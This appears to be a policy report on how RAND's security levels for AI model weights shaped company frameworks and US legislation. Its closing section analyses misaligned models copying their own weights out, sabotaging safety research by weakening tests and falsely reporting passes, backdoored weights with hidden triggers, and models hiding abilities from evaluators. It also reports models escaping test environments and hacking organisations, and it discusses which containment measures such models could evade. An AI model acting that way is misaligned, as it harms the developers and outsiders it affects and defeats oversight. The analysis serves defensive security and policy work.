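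According to Axios, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and stopped a significant number of projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead.

In November, OpenAI gave more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes training frontier models without live internet access. The company runs the models in restricted environments on virtual machines and cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models then test the barriers by trying to break out. OpenAI had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

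These barriers resemble some of RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5, which also isolate systems and restrict outgoing data. But OpenAI introduced them to contain its models, and a network that does this well could still be vulnerable to theft by people, such as an employee who carries out a drive.

OpenAI describes its defences against theft in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies alongside the Preparedness Framework. The company wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers not only the secrecy of the company's critical assets, which is RAND's concern, but also their integrity and availability. It does not mention RAND's levels or grade attackers by skill and resources.

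OpenAI's examples of security measures match or resemble items on RAND's lists for SL1 to SL3. Encryption, access logs and multi-factor authentication belong to SL1. Tests by outside hackers and round-the-clock incident response appear at SL2. OpenAI also restricts the interfaces to its model parameters, requires approval from several people for access, and monitors staff for unusual behaviour, which resemble parts of SL3. OpenAI notes that its list is incomplete, so the list doesn't show which level the company has reached.

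OpenAI does have some outside checks on its security. It is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and auditors produce SOC 2 Type II reports on whether its controls worked over a period of time. These audits give more assurance than a company's own promise, but neither scheme requires a company to be able to stop a particular kind of attacker, so a company that keeps customer records can pass as well as one that keeps frontier weights.

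The table puts the main wordings side by side.

| Policy | Date | Wording on security | Use of RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Security "appropriately tailored" to prevent exfiltration | Written before RAND's final report |
| OpenAI, second Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company judges each threat itself |
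| Anthropic, version 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders | Attacker classes on its own scale |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Controls "generally aligned with RAND SL N" | Names levels, adopts the aims only |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | "Roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds | Names SL4, as advice to the industry |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Undated | "Layered controls" for networks, devices and staff | None |

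### Biological weapons at three companies

All three companies have a threshold for a model that helps people with modest skills or resources to make biological weapons.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Actors with low to medium resources | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background |
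| What they can do with it | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and use it | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Compared with | A world without generative AI | Not stated | The tools available in 2021 |
| Security for the weights | SL2+ | ASL-3 or better at Anthropic; precautions against opportunistic theft for the industry | A general list of measures, the same for every tier of risk |

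These thresholds are similar, but a model could cross one and not another. A model that helps a novice grow a known pathogen but not spread it would probably meet OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic's also requires the novice to be able to use the weapon. Two companies could therefore test the same model and correctly report different results.

Anthropic's recommendation for the industry uses almost the same word as RAND's name for OC2, "professional opportunistic efforts". If both refer to the same attackers, Anthropic is recommending roughly SL2, slightly less than Google DeepMind recommends. Anthropic's own ASL-3 protections go further, since they should also stop organised criminals. In practice the two companies may protect such a model about equally well, but their policies are not detailed enough to confirm it.

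The companies differ far more over a model that helps experts create new weapons. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry. Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for this capability, so it would recommend SL2+ for a model that had crossed its existing threshold. OpenAI puts the capability in its highest tier but doesn't assign it a specific security level.

Under RAND's attacker categories, SL4 should withstand attackers with budgets up to a thousand times the maximum for SL2. Even if SL2+ could stop an OC3 operation costing $1 million, Anthropic would still be asking for protection against one costing $10 million.

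Google DeepMind and Anthropic both argue for lower security in the novice case. Google DeepMind thinks the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. Anthropic expects dangerous access to spread more through jailbreaks than through theft. Both arguments seem right about a terrorist group that tries to break in by itself. They are weaker if a capable hacker steals the weights for another reason and then publishes or sells them, because people who could never have stolen the weights could then use them.

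Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging. To justify SL2+, it would therefore need to show that OC3 groups are unlikely either to want a weapon themselves or to steal the weights and pass them on. A criminal gang might steal the weights just to demand a ransom, and publish them if the company refused to pay.

### How far the promises can be compared

RAND's vocabulary has made some comparisons between companies possible. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend SL4 for a model that automates AI research, but they differ widely on new biological weapons. In 2023 a reader would have had to compare phrases such as "unlikely" and "appropriately tailored".

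The comparison mostly concerns recommendations, and the companies have different rules for when they may do less. Google DeepMind may consider its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's rule is therefore stricter, although its policy does not use RAND's levels.

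An outsider also needs to know what protection a company has now. Google DeepMind writes that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, but it does not give a level for its current systems. Independent reviewers have complained more about this lack of evidence than about which scale companies use.

Frontier Risk's outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes SL2+ as an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with limited external accountability. The same people who choose the security level can therefore decide whether the company has reached it.

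AI Lab Watch wanted OpenAI to publish the results of test attacks, or at least statements such as "we got competent red-teamers to try attack X and they failed". It also asked for publicly reported audits and a public record of security incidents, noting that OpenAI had previously declined to share incidents. Such evidence would be useful whether or not a company used RAND's scale. If Google DeepMind published it, for example, readers could judge whether SL2+ is closer to SL2 or to SL3.

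Anthropic has gone some way towards outside review. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models that includes a description of its security measures. If a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and redacts information that a safety researcher would need, Anthropic must show the redacted parts to an outside reviewer, who publishes an assessment. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. For less capable models, such a review is optional unless the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic asks for one. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

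Companies could also report their progress against RAND's 262 controls for SL3. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's came out before RAND published the controls in August 2026, and neither company ties a capability threshold to numbered controls.

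## How legislators and officials used the levels

American lawmakers have taken up the aim of RAND's top levels, protecting model weights against the most capable states, more readily than the numbered levels themselves. They have sought this protection in laws, bills and letters from 2025 and 2026, but the detailed requirements they cite are already followed by government contractors. The proposals that use the levels by name have come from RAND and from Sella Nevo, who co-wrote its 2024 report.

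### A defence law with its own security levels

The annual defence act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems that the Department of Defense acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. It defines these systems to include "numerical parameters (including model weights)", source code, training data and details of the methods for developing the model. The definition therefore covers many of the algorithmic insights that RAND left out in 2024.

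One paragraph has the heading "Security levels", though it contains no numbered grades. It gives priority to the most capable systems, which "may be of highest interest to cyber threat actors". The strictest requirements for these systems must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". US law defines national security systems as government systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. RAND says SL5 should match the protection of Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, so Congress's strictest requirements may be close to SL5. But some national security systems hold much less sensitive material, so a contractor could probably meet Congress's requirements and still fall well short of SL5.

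Section 1513 does not name RAND or its levels. Congress told the defence department to draw on NIST's SP 800 series and to build on existing schemes such as CMMC, the department's certification programme for contractors. RAND's SL3 list refers to both, so a developer that had completed it would already have done some of the work. The overlap doesn't show that Congress borrowed from RAND, because defence officials would have started with their own standards anyway.

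RAND grades security by the kind of attacker it can stop and leaves others to decide which level each model needs. Congress gave that decision to the department. Security must be "proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks" that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the system, so officials will have to judge how dangerous each system is.

The Secretary must also weigh better security against slower AI development. This trade-off could matter most for the strictest measures, such as RAND's limits on outgoing data. Section 1513 applies only to companies that develop, store or run AI for the department, and Lawfare points out that the standards will become requirements in the relevant contracts. The department's progress report to Congress was due in mid-June 2026.

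### Guidance from the National Security Agency

In June 2025, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House introduced U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write an "AI security playbook". According to a summary in Congress Docket's *119 hr 3919*, the playbook would cover AI systems with critical capabilities that would pose a grave threat to national security if stolen. Examples include systems that match or exceed human experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy and self-improvement.

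This list closely resembles the capability thresholds in company safety frameworks. But developers worried about autonomy partly because an autonomous model might escape, while the bill lists it among the capabilities that would make a stolen model dangerous.

According to FedScoop, the playbook would set out strategies against cyber threats, including measures to protect model weights. It would also identify weak points in the supply chain that could help an attacker build similar AI or undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of American systems. Senators introduced their own version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, which asks the NSA for "guidance".

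The Senate bill had not passed by February 2026, but much of its idea had already become law. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) has the same heading as the bill's main section, "Artificial Intelligence security guidance". It requires the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation states, and to work with outside organisations.

The NSA may be able to settle some disagreements among RAND's experts about SL4 and SL5, because it has access to secret evidence about state attacks. It can issue the guidance in classified or unclassified form. Classified guidance could include more detail about real attacks, but the public could not use it to compare companies, and staff without a clearance could not read it.

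### Other rules about weights

The American and British governments both addressed the security of model weights in October 2023, about seven months before RAND's final report. President Biden's executive order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected the weights. The British government recommended securing weights in a paper on frontier AI safety. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

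In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, calls for technical standards for military and intelligence data centres that can resist attacks by the most capable states, which is close to the aim of SL5.

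California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. RAND's levels also start from the attackers to be stopped, and SL3 addresses roughly this class.

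### A national sprint to SL5

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Nevo proposes that the US government lead a programme to make SL5 possible. He argues that companies will not do enough alone because they would bear only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer. A company that spends heavily on security can also fall behind rivals that do not.

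The White House would coordinate the work of the defence, commerce and energy departments, the NSA and other agencies. Nevo divides it into five areas:

- **Software.** DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to replace insecure code and to prove mathematically that a program does what it should.
- **Hardware.** The government would share technology against tampering that it has sometimes kept to itself. It would also trace AI components from the factory to the data centre, including how they are shipped.
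- **Staff.** Federal agencies would design background checks for people with access to sensitive AI systems. This might require changes to employment law, for which the nuclear industry offers a precedent.
- **Buildings.** The government would begin with small data centres that run models but do not train them. It would then build full-scale SL5 centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and own them while private partners helped to operate them.
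- **Testing and intelligence.** The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, break-ins, deception and insiders' credentials. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about threats.

Nevo calls the goal "optionality". The government would develop the tools for SL5 now, and officials or companies could decide later whether to use them. He argues that this would not in itself slow AI development. That is true of most of the research, but the buildings would cost money even if no one used them. A company would also have to practise working under SL5 restrictions before it could switch to them quickly.

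Private testers cannot imitate a leading state, which is a serious problem with the top levels that the quarterly attacks would address. The agencies already have the tools, so each test would cost them much less than building an OC5 operation. But Nevo also wants companies to fix critical weaknesses quickly. An agency that revealed a valuable software flaw in a test might no longer be able to use it against foreign targets, so it would have a reason to hold back its best tools.

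Government ownership would also let officials accredit a data centre independently, whereas a company accredits its own sites under the SL5 Task Force's draft. The drawback is that a developer that also wanted to protect its weights from its own government would have to store them in a government-owned building.

Nevo wants to prevent malicious changes and sabotage as well as theft, which goes beyond the definition of SL5 in RAND's 2024 report. The design for a secure inference centre that RAND published in August 2026 fits his first step for buildings.

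### How other industries enforce security

Even if the tools existed, someone would have to make companies use them. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at how American regulators and industry bodies do this in other fields. They say they examined seven compliance regimes, but their table lists eight, which cover nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, classified defence work, unclassified defence work, cloud services, health records and payment cards.

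The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, using the 2024 levels and measures to guide the discussion. They asked which measures companies found hardest and where the government could help.

Mitch and colleagues found that successful regimes need a capable organisation in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. If one of these is weak, compliance becomes patchy. They offer four options for AI:

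| Option | Who would run it | Who would have to comply | Security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | All developers of high-risk models | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, by extending FedRAMP | Developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium |
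| Industry certification | An industry consortium | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Nobody | Low | None |

Under the strictest option, developers would register their models, submit security plans, and face inspections and government test attacks. Penalties would rise with the seriousness of the violation and could include suspending a company's operations. This option has the best chance of protecting weights against leading states, because companies could not avoid it by turning down government work.

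The strictest option would sort models into risk tiers, and Mitch and colleagues suggest possible thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Regulators can measure computing power fairly easily, but the thresholds would need frequent revision. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then two years after a model is trained just above a threshold, developers could match it with one-eighth of the computing power. The newer model would fall well below the threshold but be just as dangerous if stolen.

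The paper does not recommend one option for everyone. Officials who expect catastrophic harm from AI have more reason to accept heavy regulation than officials who do not. The comparison with nuclear power is uncertain, because there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing serious harm to society. Strict rules could also favour rich companies over small ones, or give an advantage to foreign developers that do not have to follow them.

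Section 1513, which Congress passed after this study, is closest to the second option because it works through government purchasing. It has the same weakness, which is that a developer can avoid the requirements by not selling to the Department of Defense, even if its weights are the ones a foreign state most wants.

### Questions to the companies

Members of Congress have also asked companies how well they protect their weights. On 29 April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of nine companies about Chinese espionage. Senator Banks's office (2026) published the text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*.

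The senators quote, without naming a source, a definition of weights as the "learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". The wording closely resembles RAND's summary of its 2024 report. The senators do not mention the security levels, but they draw the same distinction RAND drew between weights and the knowledge needed to make them. They write that stealing weights is less like taking a blueprint than "stealing a finished AI product".

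Several of the senators' questions would help an outsider estimate a company's level. They ask whether each company believes it can "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers, and how many people have privileged access to them. RAND's SL3 allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights. The senators' question about access also covers indirect access and "weight-adjacent assets", so an answer above 20 would not prove that a company falls short of SL3, but officials would have reason to ask how many of those people could copy the weights.

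Grassley and Banks also ask how many Chinese nationals each company employs and which roles are closed to them. Nationality is a crude way to identify an insider threat. The senators note that people with family or financial ties to mainland China may be vulnerable to pressure, and citizenship alone would not reveal that risk. Two-person approval and limits on copying protect against insiders of any nationality.

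On 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and asked what they do to prevent such thefts, according to a translated Reuters report (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*).

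Khanna described two of the fears that developers had written down by 2023. He warned that China could wipe out America's lead in AI by stealing an advanced model's weights, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Alper notes that there are few known thefts of model weights but many reports of distillation. The answers to Khanna's letters might not show how common theft is, because companies can report only the attempts they have noticed.

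### A model as the thief

Officials have also begun to ask about the possibility that a model might copy itself out of a company's systems. Grassley and Banks ask what each company would tell the government if a foreign actor took the weights. They separately ask what it would tell the government if one of its own models "attempted to exfiltrate model weights" or acted against its operator's intent in a way that threatened national security.

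Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. The bill applies to developers that supply frontier models to the Department of Defense. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes both theft of the weights by anyone and cases in which "a model autonomously attempts to exfiltrate such model weights". The definition also covers tampering with training data, deceptive behaviour and unauthorised autonomous action.

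The bill is broader than RAND's levels. It would also count attempts and serious weaknesses as incidents, even if no theft succeeded. The Senate sent the bill to its Armed Services Committee. In the House, an Armed Services subcommittee's separate draft for the next annual defence act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities to the department.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to the two companies in August to ask how this had happened, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Representative Casar's office (2026) published a letter to the Speaker of the House that calls for open hearings with the companies' chief executives. The lawmakers were concerned about harm to other organisations,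 which a model can cause without copying its own weights.

### When the government holds a copy

Under an executive order of June 2026, officials may have to protect model weights themselves. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine frontier models before release. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the 30-day early access window gives the government a pre-release copy. The order makes access conditional on "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection". It also cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for new models, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

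As in OpenAI's first framework, the word "appropriate" does not specify which attackers the protection should stop. If a developer kept its weights at SL4 and the government kept its copy at SL2, a professional criminal gang could try to steal the government's copy instead. A requirement that the government match the developer's level would be easier to check, but a reliable check would require an independent assessment.

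Senators have criticised the standards officials use in these reviews. In August, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, announced a letter from five Democrats about the order and the opaque way officials judge a model's risk to national security. The same month, Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter warning that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models. The letters concern which models the government lets people use, but unpublished security requirements would leave developers similarly uncertain.

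### Attention shifts to distillation

Early congressional discussion focused on theft. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2025, former cyber official Nicholas Andersen suggested that it might be time to treat AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure (The Washington Times, 2025). By 2026, witnesses were also warning about distillation.

In April 2026, Mahmood told the House select committee on China that Chinese AI was generally considered about seven months behind American AI. He said Chinese companies' progress increasingly came from a state-backed campaign to extract and steal American technology. Meserole (2026) testified in June on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In that testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, he said efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against hostile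 distillation.

Meserole also recommended building on established security practices, such as access controls, test attacks and several layers of defence, and argued that frontier AI does not need entirely new ones. RAND also lists all of these, but in his testimony he set no minimum strength for them. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole said he would not advocate particular policies.

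A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November emphasises extraction more than stolen files. It finds that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committee recommends sharing more information about threats, strengthening defences and penalising those who extract capabilities illicitly. Stronger weight security would do little to prevent extraction by distillation.

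## Misalignment: what a standard against theft covers and what it leaves out

Like distillation, misalignment is a danger that good weight security does little to reduce. A developer could keep its weights perfectly secret and still do great harm with a misaligned model, because secrecy does not change how the model behaves.

### What RAND set aside

RAND limited its 2024 report to the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of model weights. In its chapter on scope, it named other parts of AI security that it considered important but would not cover:

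- keeping a model's architecture, training data and source code secret
- protecting the model's integrity and availability
- preventing people from misusing a model through its normal interface
- planning how to limit the harm after a theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* left some attacks off its list of 38 because they are less likely to help anyone steal a model. One example is poisoning the training data, which can change what a model does.

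RAND's exclusion of these risks doesn't imply that it thought they were small. It mentions harm from the unintended consequences of deploying AI in its introduction, and in its conclusion it asks for more work on the secrecy, integrity and availability of the other critical parts of AI systems.

The list of exclusions doesn't mention misaligned models, so readers have to work out how far the levels apply to such models. The word "copying" could include copying by the model itself. But RAND's preface describes the problem as protecting models from "malicious actors", and its attacker categories compare each operation with the work of a number of people. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an online guide for people who might work on AI security, describes RAND's subject as theft by "a malicious human actor" and lists a rogue AI system that copies itself out as a separate danger.

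### From "containment" to "security"

Before RAND's report came out, Anthropic's 2023 policy used a wider term, "containment," for safeguards against the danger of merely possessing a model, whether from theft or from the model's own escape. Anthropic required these safeguards before it would store the weights. A separate set of "deployment" measures dealt with harm from using a model, including misuse by the company's own staff.

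Some critics later pointed out that "containment" had covered escape by the model itself as well as theft. The original text supports them, but the wider term made little practical difference at first. Anthropic thought models at its next tier, ASL-3, were unlikely to escape, so the containment measures for that tier "primarily concern security" against human thieves.

Anthropic's early sketch of the next tier, ASL-4, gave more attention to the risk that the model itself might help with a theft. Anthropic wrote that theft should be prohibitively costly for a state "even with the help of a significant number of employees and the model itself". Automated systems would monitor all internal and external use of the model for attempts to take the weights or change a training run. An alarm would trigger a shutdown, and testers would have to confirm that the model could not do harm faster than the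 shutdown could stop it. Anthropic also wanted positive evidence that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures. It called this a guess and promised only to define ASL-4 properly before it trained an ASL-3 model.

In October 2024, five months after RAND's report, Anthropic dropped the term "containment" and divided its safeguards into Deployment Standards and Security Standards. The Security Standards were to protect models from "unauthorized access, theft, or compromise by malicious actors", which does not obviously include a model that escapes on its own. Anthropic's list of the most notable changes uses the new term but does not mention or explain the removal of "containment". RAND's report may have influenced the choice, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

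The list does include a related change, which concerns models that can replicate themselves. Under the 2023 policy, early signs of this ability were enough to require ASL-3. In 2024 Anthropic decided that they would prompt more testing instead. It explained that it had needed some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought the level of replication it had first considered required ASL-3. It left the risk that an AI system "attempts to subvert the goals of its operators" to future versions of the policy.

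The 2024 policy was narrower in some ways but broader in others. Anthropic wanted its Security Standards to maintain the integrity of its models, which RAND's levels do not address. For a model that could automate AI research, it also expected to require a strong argument about the risk of misaligned goals. Anthropic had in effect split containment into two questions: whether an attacker could steal the model and whether the model would behave. A model's escape falls under both, because it depends on the model's aims and on the strength of the barriers around it. If a company gives these questions to separate teams, each team might expect the other to deal with escape.

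### Five cases

The table applies RAND's definition to five ways in which a frontier model could cause serious harm.

| Case | Does RAND's definition apply? | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| A state steals the weights | Yes | The secrecy of the weights |
| A model copies its own weights out | The act fits, but the attacker may not | The secrecy of the weights and the developer's control of the model |
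| A model stays in place and sabotages research | No | The integrity of the research |
| Someone secretly alters the weights | No | The integrity of the weights |
| A developer at SL5 deploys a misaligned model | No | Possibly nothing that a security team would check |

RAND designed SL4 and SL5 to protect weights from theft by states, so all of their measures are relevant to that threat. A state could still succeed, and RAND did not cover what to do after a theft.

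Preventing theft also reduces one risk from misalignment. Someone who steals a misaligned model gets its bad aims along with its abilities, but probably not its developer's monitoring. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists outcomes worth preventing, including one in which a thief steals a model that can improve itself, runs it without adequate controls, uses it to build something far more capable, and loses control of the result.

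If a model copied its own weights out of the developer's systems, a copy would be running where the developer could not reach it, as after a theft. Keeping the weights on a few isolated servers and limiting what data can leave those servers would make this harder. So would RAND's SL3 rule that even authorised users may work with the weights only in ways that make copying difficult.

Developers still don't know how strong an attacker to plan for when the attacker is their own model. A model might have the technical skill of a large team and an insider's access, but no money and no way to enter a building. RAND's scores also depend on the attacker's willingness to act, and nobody knows how a misaligned model would weigh the risk of being caught. *Securing AI from exfiltration* suggests a project to map the steps by which a model could copy itself out under SL3 and SL4 controls. If that work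 has not been done, a developer cannot assume that SL3 is as effective against its own model as against a criminal gang.

Suppose a developer uses a model to test its successor's safety, and the model sabotages the research by secretly making a test too easy and then reporting that the successor passed. RAND's definition does not apply because the weights never move.

Some of RAND's measures would still help. At SL2, a company records all sensitive interactions in a log that nobody can edit. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and the company often compares its software with a protected reference copy, called a gold image. A mismatch may reveal tampering. RAND notes that a company could extend this check to protect the whole system's integrity, but asks for it only for software that keeps the weights secure. The check would probably not cover the test that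 the model weakened.

Sabotaged research is harder to detect than stolen data. A machine can measure a terabyte of data leaving a building, but a reviewer has to understand an experiment to notice that it is badly designed. Even then, the experiment looks much the same whether its designer was careless or dishonest.

**Someone secretly alters the weights.** A task Anthropic proposed in 2023 to test models' autonomy shows what such a change could look like. The model under test had to retrain a small open model to insult anyone who asked for its birthday and otherwise behave as before. A tester who never asked about birthdays would find nothing wrong. The model under test passed if the altered model answered at least five of ten versions of the birthday question with an insult and gave reasonable answers to at least eight of ten ordinary questions. Anthropic planned to provide a cloud computing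 account with at least $250 for the work.

An insult in response to a trigger is harmless, but a hostile state or a misaligned model might choose a different trigger and a worse response. RAND's definition does not cover such an attack because the attacker takes nothing, but the measures that keep thieves away from the weights would also keep out someone who wanted to change them directly. A developer could also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished file and check it before each use. This check would work less well during training, when the weights change constantly.

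Limits on outgoing data would not help, since the harmful change comes in. An attacker who could plant poisoned examples in the data the developer collects for training might not even need access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until automated tools and human reviewers have checked it, but they concede that the best available methods cannot reliably detect a sophisticated attacker's work.

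A developer at SL5 could deploy a misaligned model even if all its security measures work and all its employees are loyal. The developer might give the model access to customers, tools or its own research without knowing that the model has unintended aims. RAND's definition does not apply to this case, because nobody steals anything.

Some measures would limit the damage from a misaligned model. RAND says sufficiently capable models should have no separate interface that avoids the usual monitoring, so the company's own staff could not use an unmonitored version. A model used only inside an isolated network could not contact the outside world directly. But RAND exempts production use from complete isolation at SL5, so a model that serves customers could still influence them through its answers.

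In this case, the developer would have to rely mainly on testing the model's behaviour, restricting what it may do, and being willing not to deploy it. A company would be making a serious mistake if it took its SL5 status as evidence that a model was safe to release, because the rating covers how well the company guards the model and doesn't assess the model's aims.

### The argument that the defences overlap

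The case for using theft defences against an escaping model is that both threats involve moving weights across the same boundary. To run outside the developer's control, a model needs a copy of its weights outside, so blocking all large transfers across that boundary would stop the model as well as a thief.

RAND gives the example of a server that holds the weights and has separate connections for incoming and outgoing data. The outgoing connection carries at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the full file, because a rounded or partial copy may still be useful. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, which would take more than 28 years to send, whether the sender is a spy, a dishonest engineer or the model itself.

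The argument also fits RAND's description of attackers at SL3. RAND tells defenders to assume that an attacker has unexpected access or abilities, perhaps from being an insider, knowing of unpublished software flaws, or having studied the system longer than the people who built it. Much of this would be true of a capable model that worked on its developer's code every day. A defence that holds under these assumptions depends less on correctly guessing who the attacker is.

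Both kinds of attacker could also take the weights in small pieces. RAND points out that code that reads a single weight looks harmless, but anyone who can run it often enough can read all of them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could steal the weights by combining several permitted operations, and that the security features of current AI chips cannot prevent this. They suggest that chips could check the order of tasks as well as each task, or that developers could allow only bundles of operations they have already shown to be safe. Either solution would work regardless of who gave the instructions. The problem may be more serious when the attacker is a model, because a model that does research may run thousands of small jobs in a normal day.

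Keeping the weights inside the developer's systems also preserves the developer's ability to turn the model off, which most other measures against misalignment do not. A model that has sabotaged research for months may have done a lot of damage, but the developer can stop it once someone notices. If the model has copied itself to computers elsewhere, stopping it may be impossible.

RAND acknowledges that the argument depends on dangerous models being large. If much smaller models became dangerous, limits on outgoing data might stop being practical. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a ten-gigabyte model could be copied out in less than three years, or in about three and a half months if a tenth of it was enough.

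### The model belongs inside

The first objection is that security mostly works by keeping attackers away from the weights. This does little against the model itself, because the developer deliberately puts it on the machines that hold the weights.

Running a model does not let it read its own weights. The computer uses the weights to calculate the model's answer, but the answer need not contain any of them. Similarly, a person can think without being able to list the connections in their brain. The model's access to its weights depends on which accounts and tools the developer gives it. If it can only receive and return text through an interface that the security team has checked, it has little more access to the weights than a customer does.

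The objection becomes stronger when a developer uses a model to do AI research. Researchers have to retrain models and study their internal workings, often with software that can read all the weights. At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run code of their choice on the weights, under strict output limits. Limiting the number of people makes sense because each person works at a limited speed and has their own motives. But thousands of copies of a model could work at once through a single account.

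Many of the usual defences against human insiders have no clear equivalent for models. RAND's SL3 list includes background checks, with extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights, but a model has no debts or previous employers to check. RAND also asks the company to tell employees that it monitors their use of the weights, to deter theft. It cites a US defence department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A model has no grudge against a manager that colleagues might hear about.

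Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of clearance for staff at an SL5 developer. The highest tiers involve interviews with the employee and with people who know them, intensive monitoring, and restrictions that continue after the employee leaves. Only the monitoring has an obvious equivalent for a model. Tests of how the model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave might replace the interviews, but a capable model might recognise the test. Anthropic raised this problem in 2023, when it warned that a misaligned ASL-4 model might be aware enough to hide its abilities.

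The table compares how well some common measures carry over.

| Measure | Human thief | Model copying itself out | Model sabotaging research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Strong | Strong, if the model is large | No effect |
| Network with no outside connection | Strong, though people can carry drives out | Strong | Little effect inside the network |
| Logs that nobody can edit | Useful | Useful | Useful only if reviewers understand the work |
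| Approval by two people | Strong, unless they work together | Useful | Useful only if reviewers understand the work |
| Background checks | Some effect | No effect | No effect |

The ratings are rough, but the measures against theft that remain most effective against a model copying itself out are physical limits, which work regardless of the attacker's motives. None of the measures is strong against sabotage, and the two that help depend on people understanding what they read.

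### A model that writes its own guards

The second objection is that the model may write the software that is supposed to contain it. At SL5, RAND wants software that the company has developed itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. This is sensible if the main worry is a supplier working for a foreign intelligence service, but in-house software would offer much less reassurance if a misaligned model had written much of it.

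The SL5 draft allows only tested and signed code to run on the systems that hold the weights. A cryptographic signature shows that nobody has changed the code since someone approved it, so code that already contained a flaw when it was approved would still pass the signature check.

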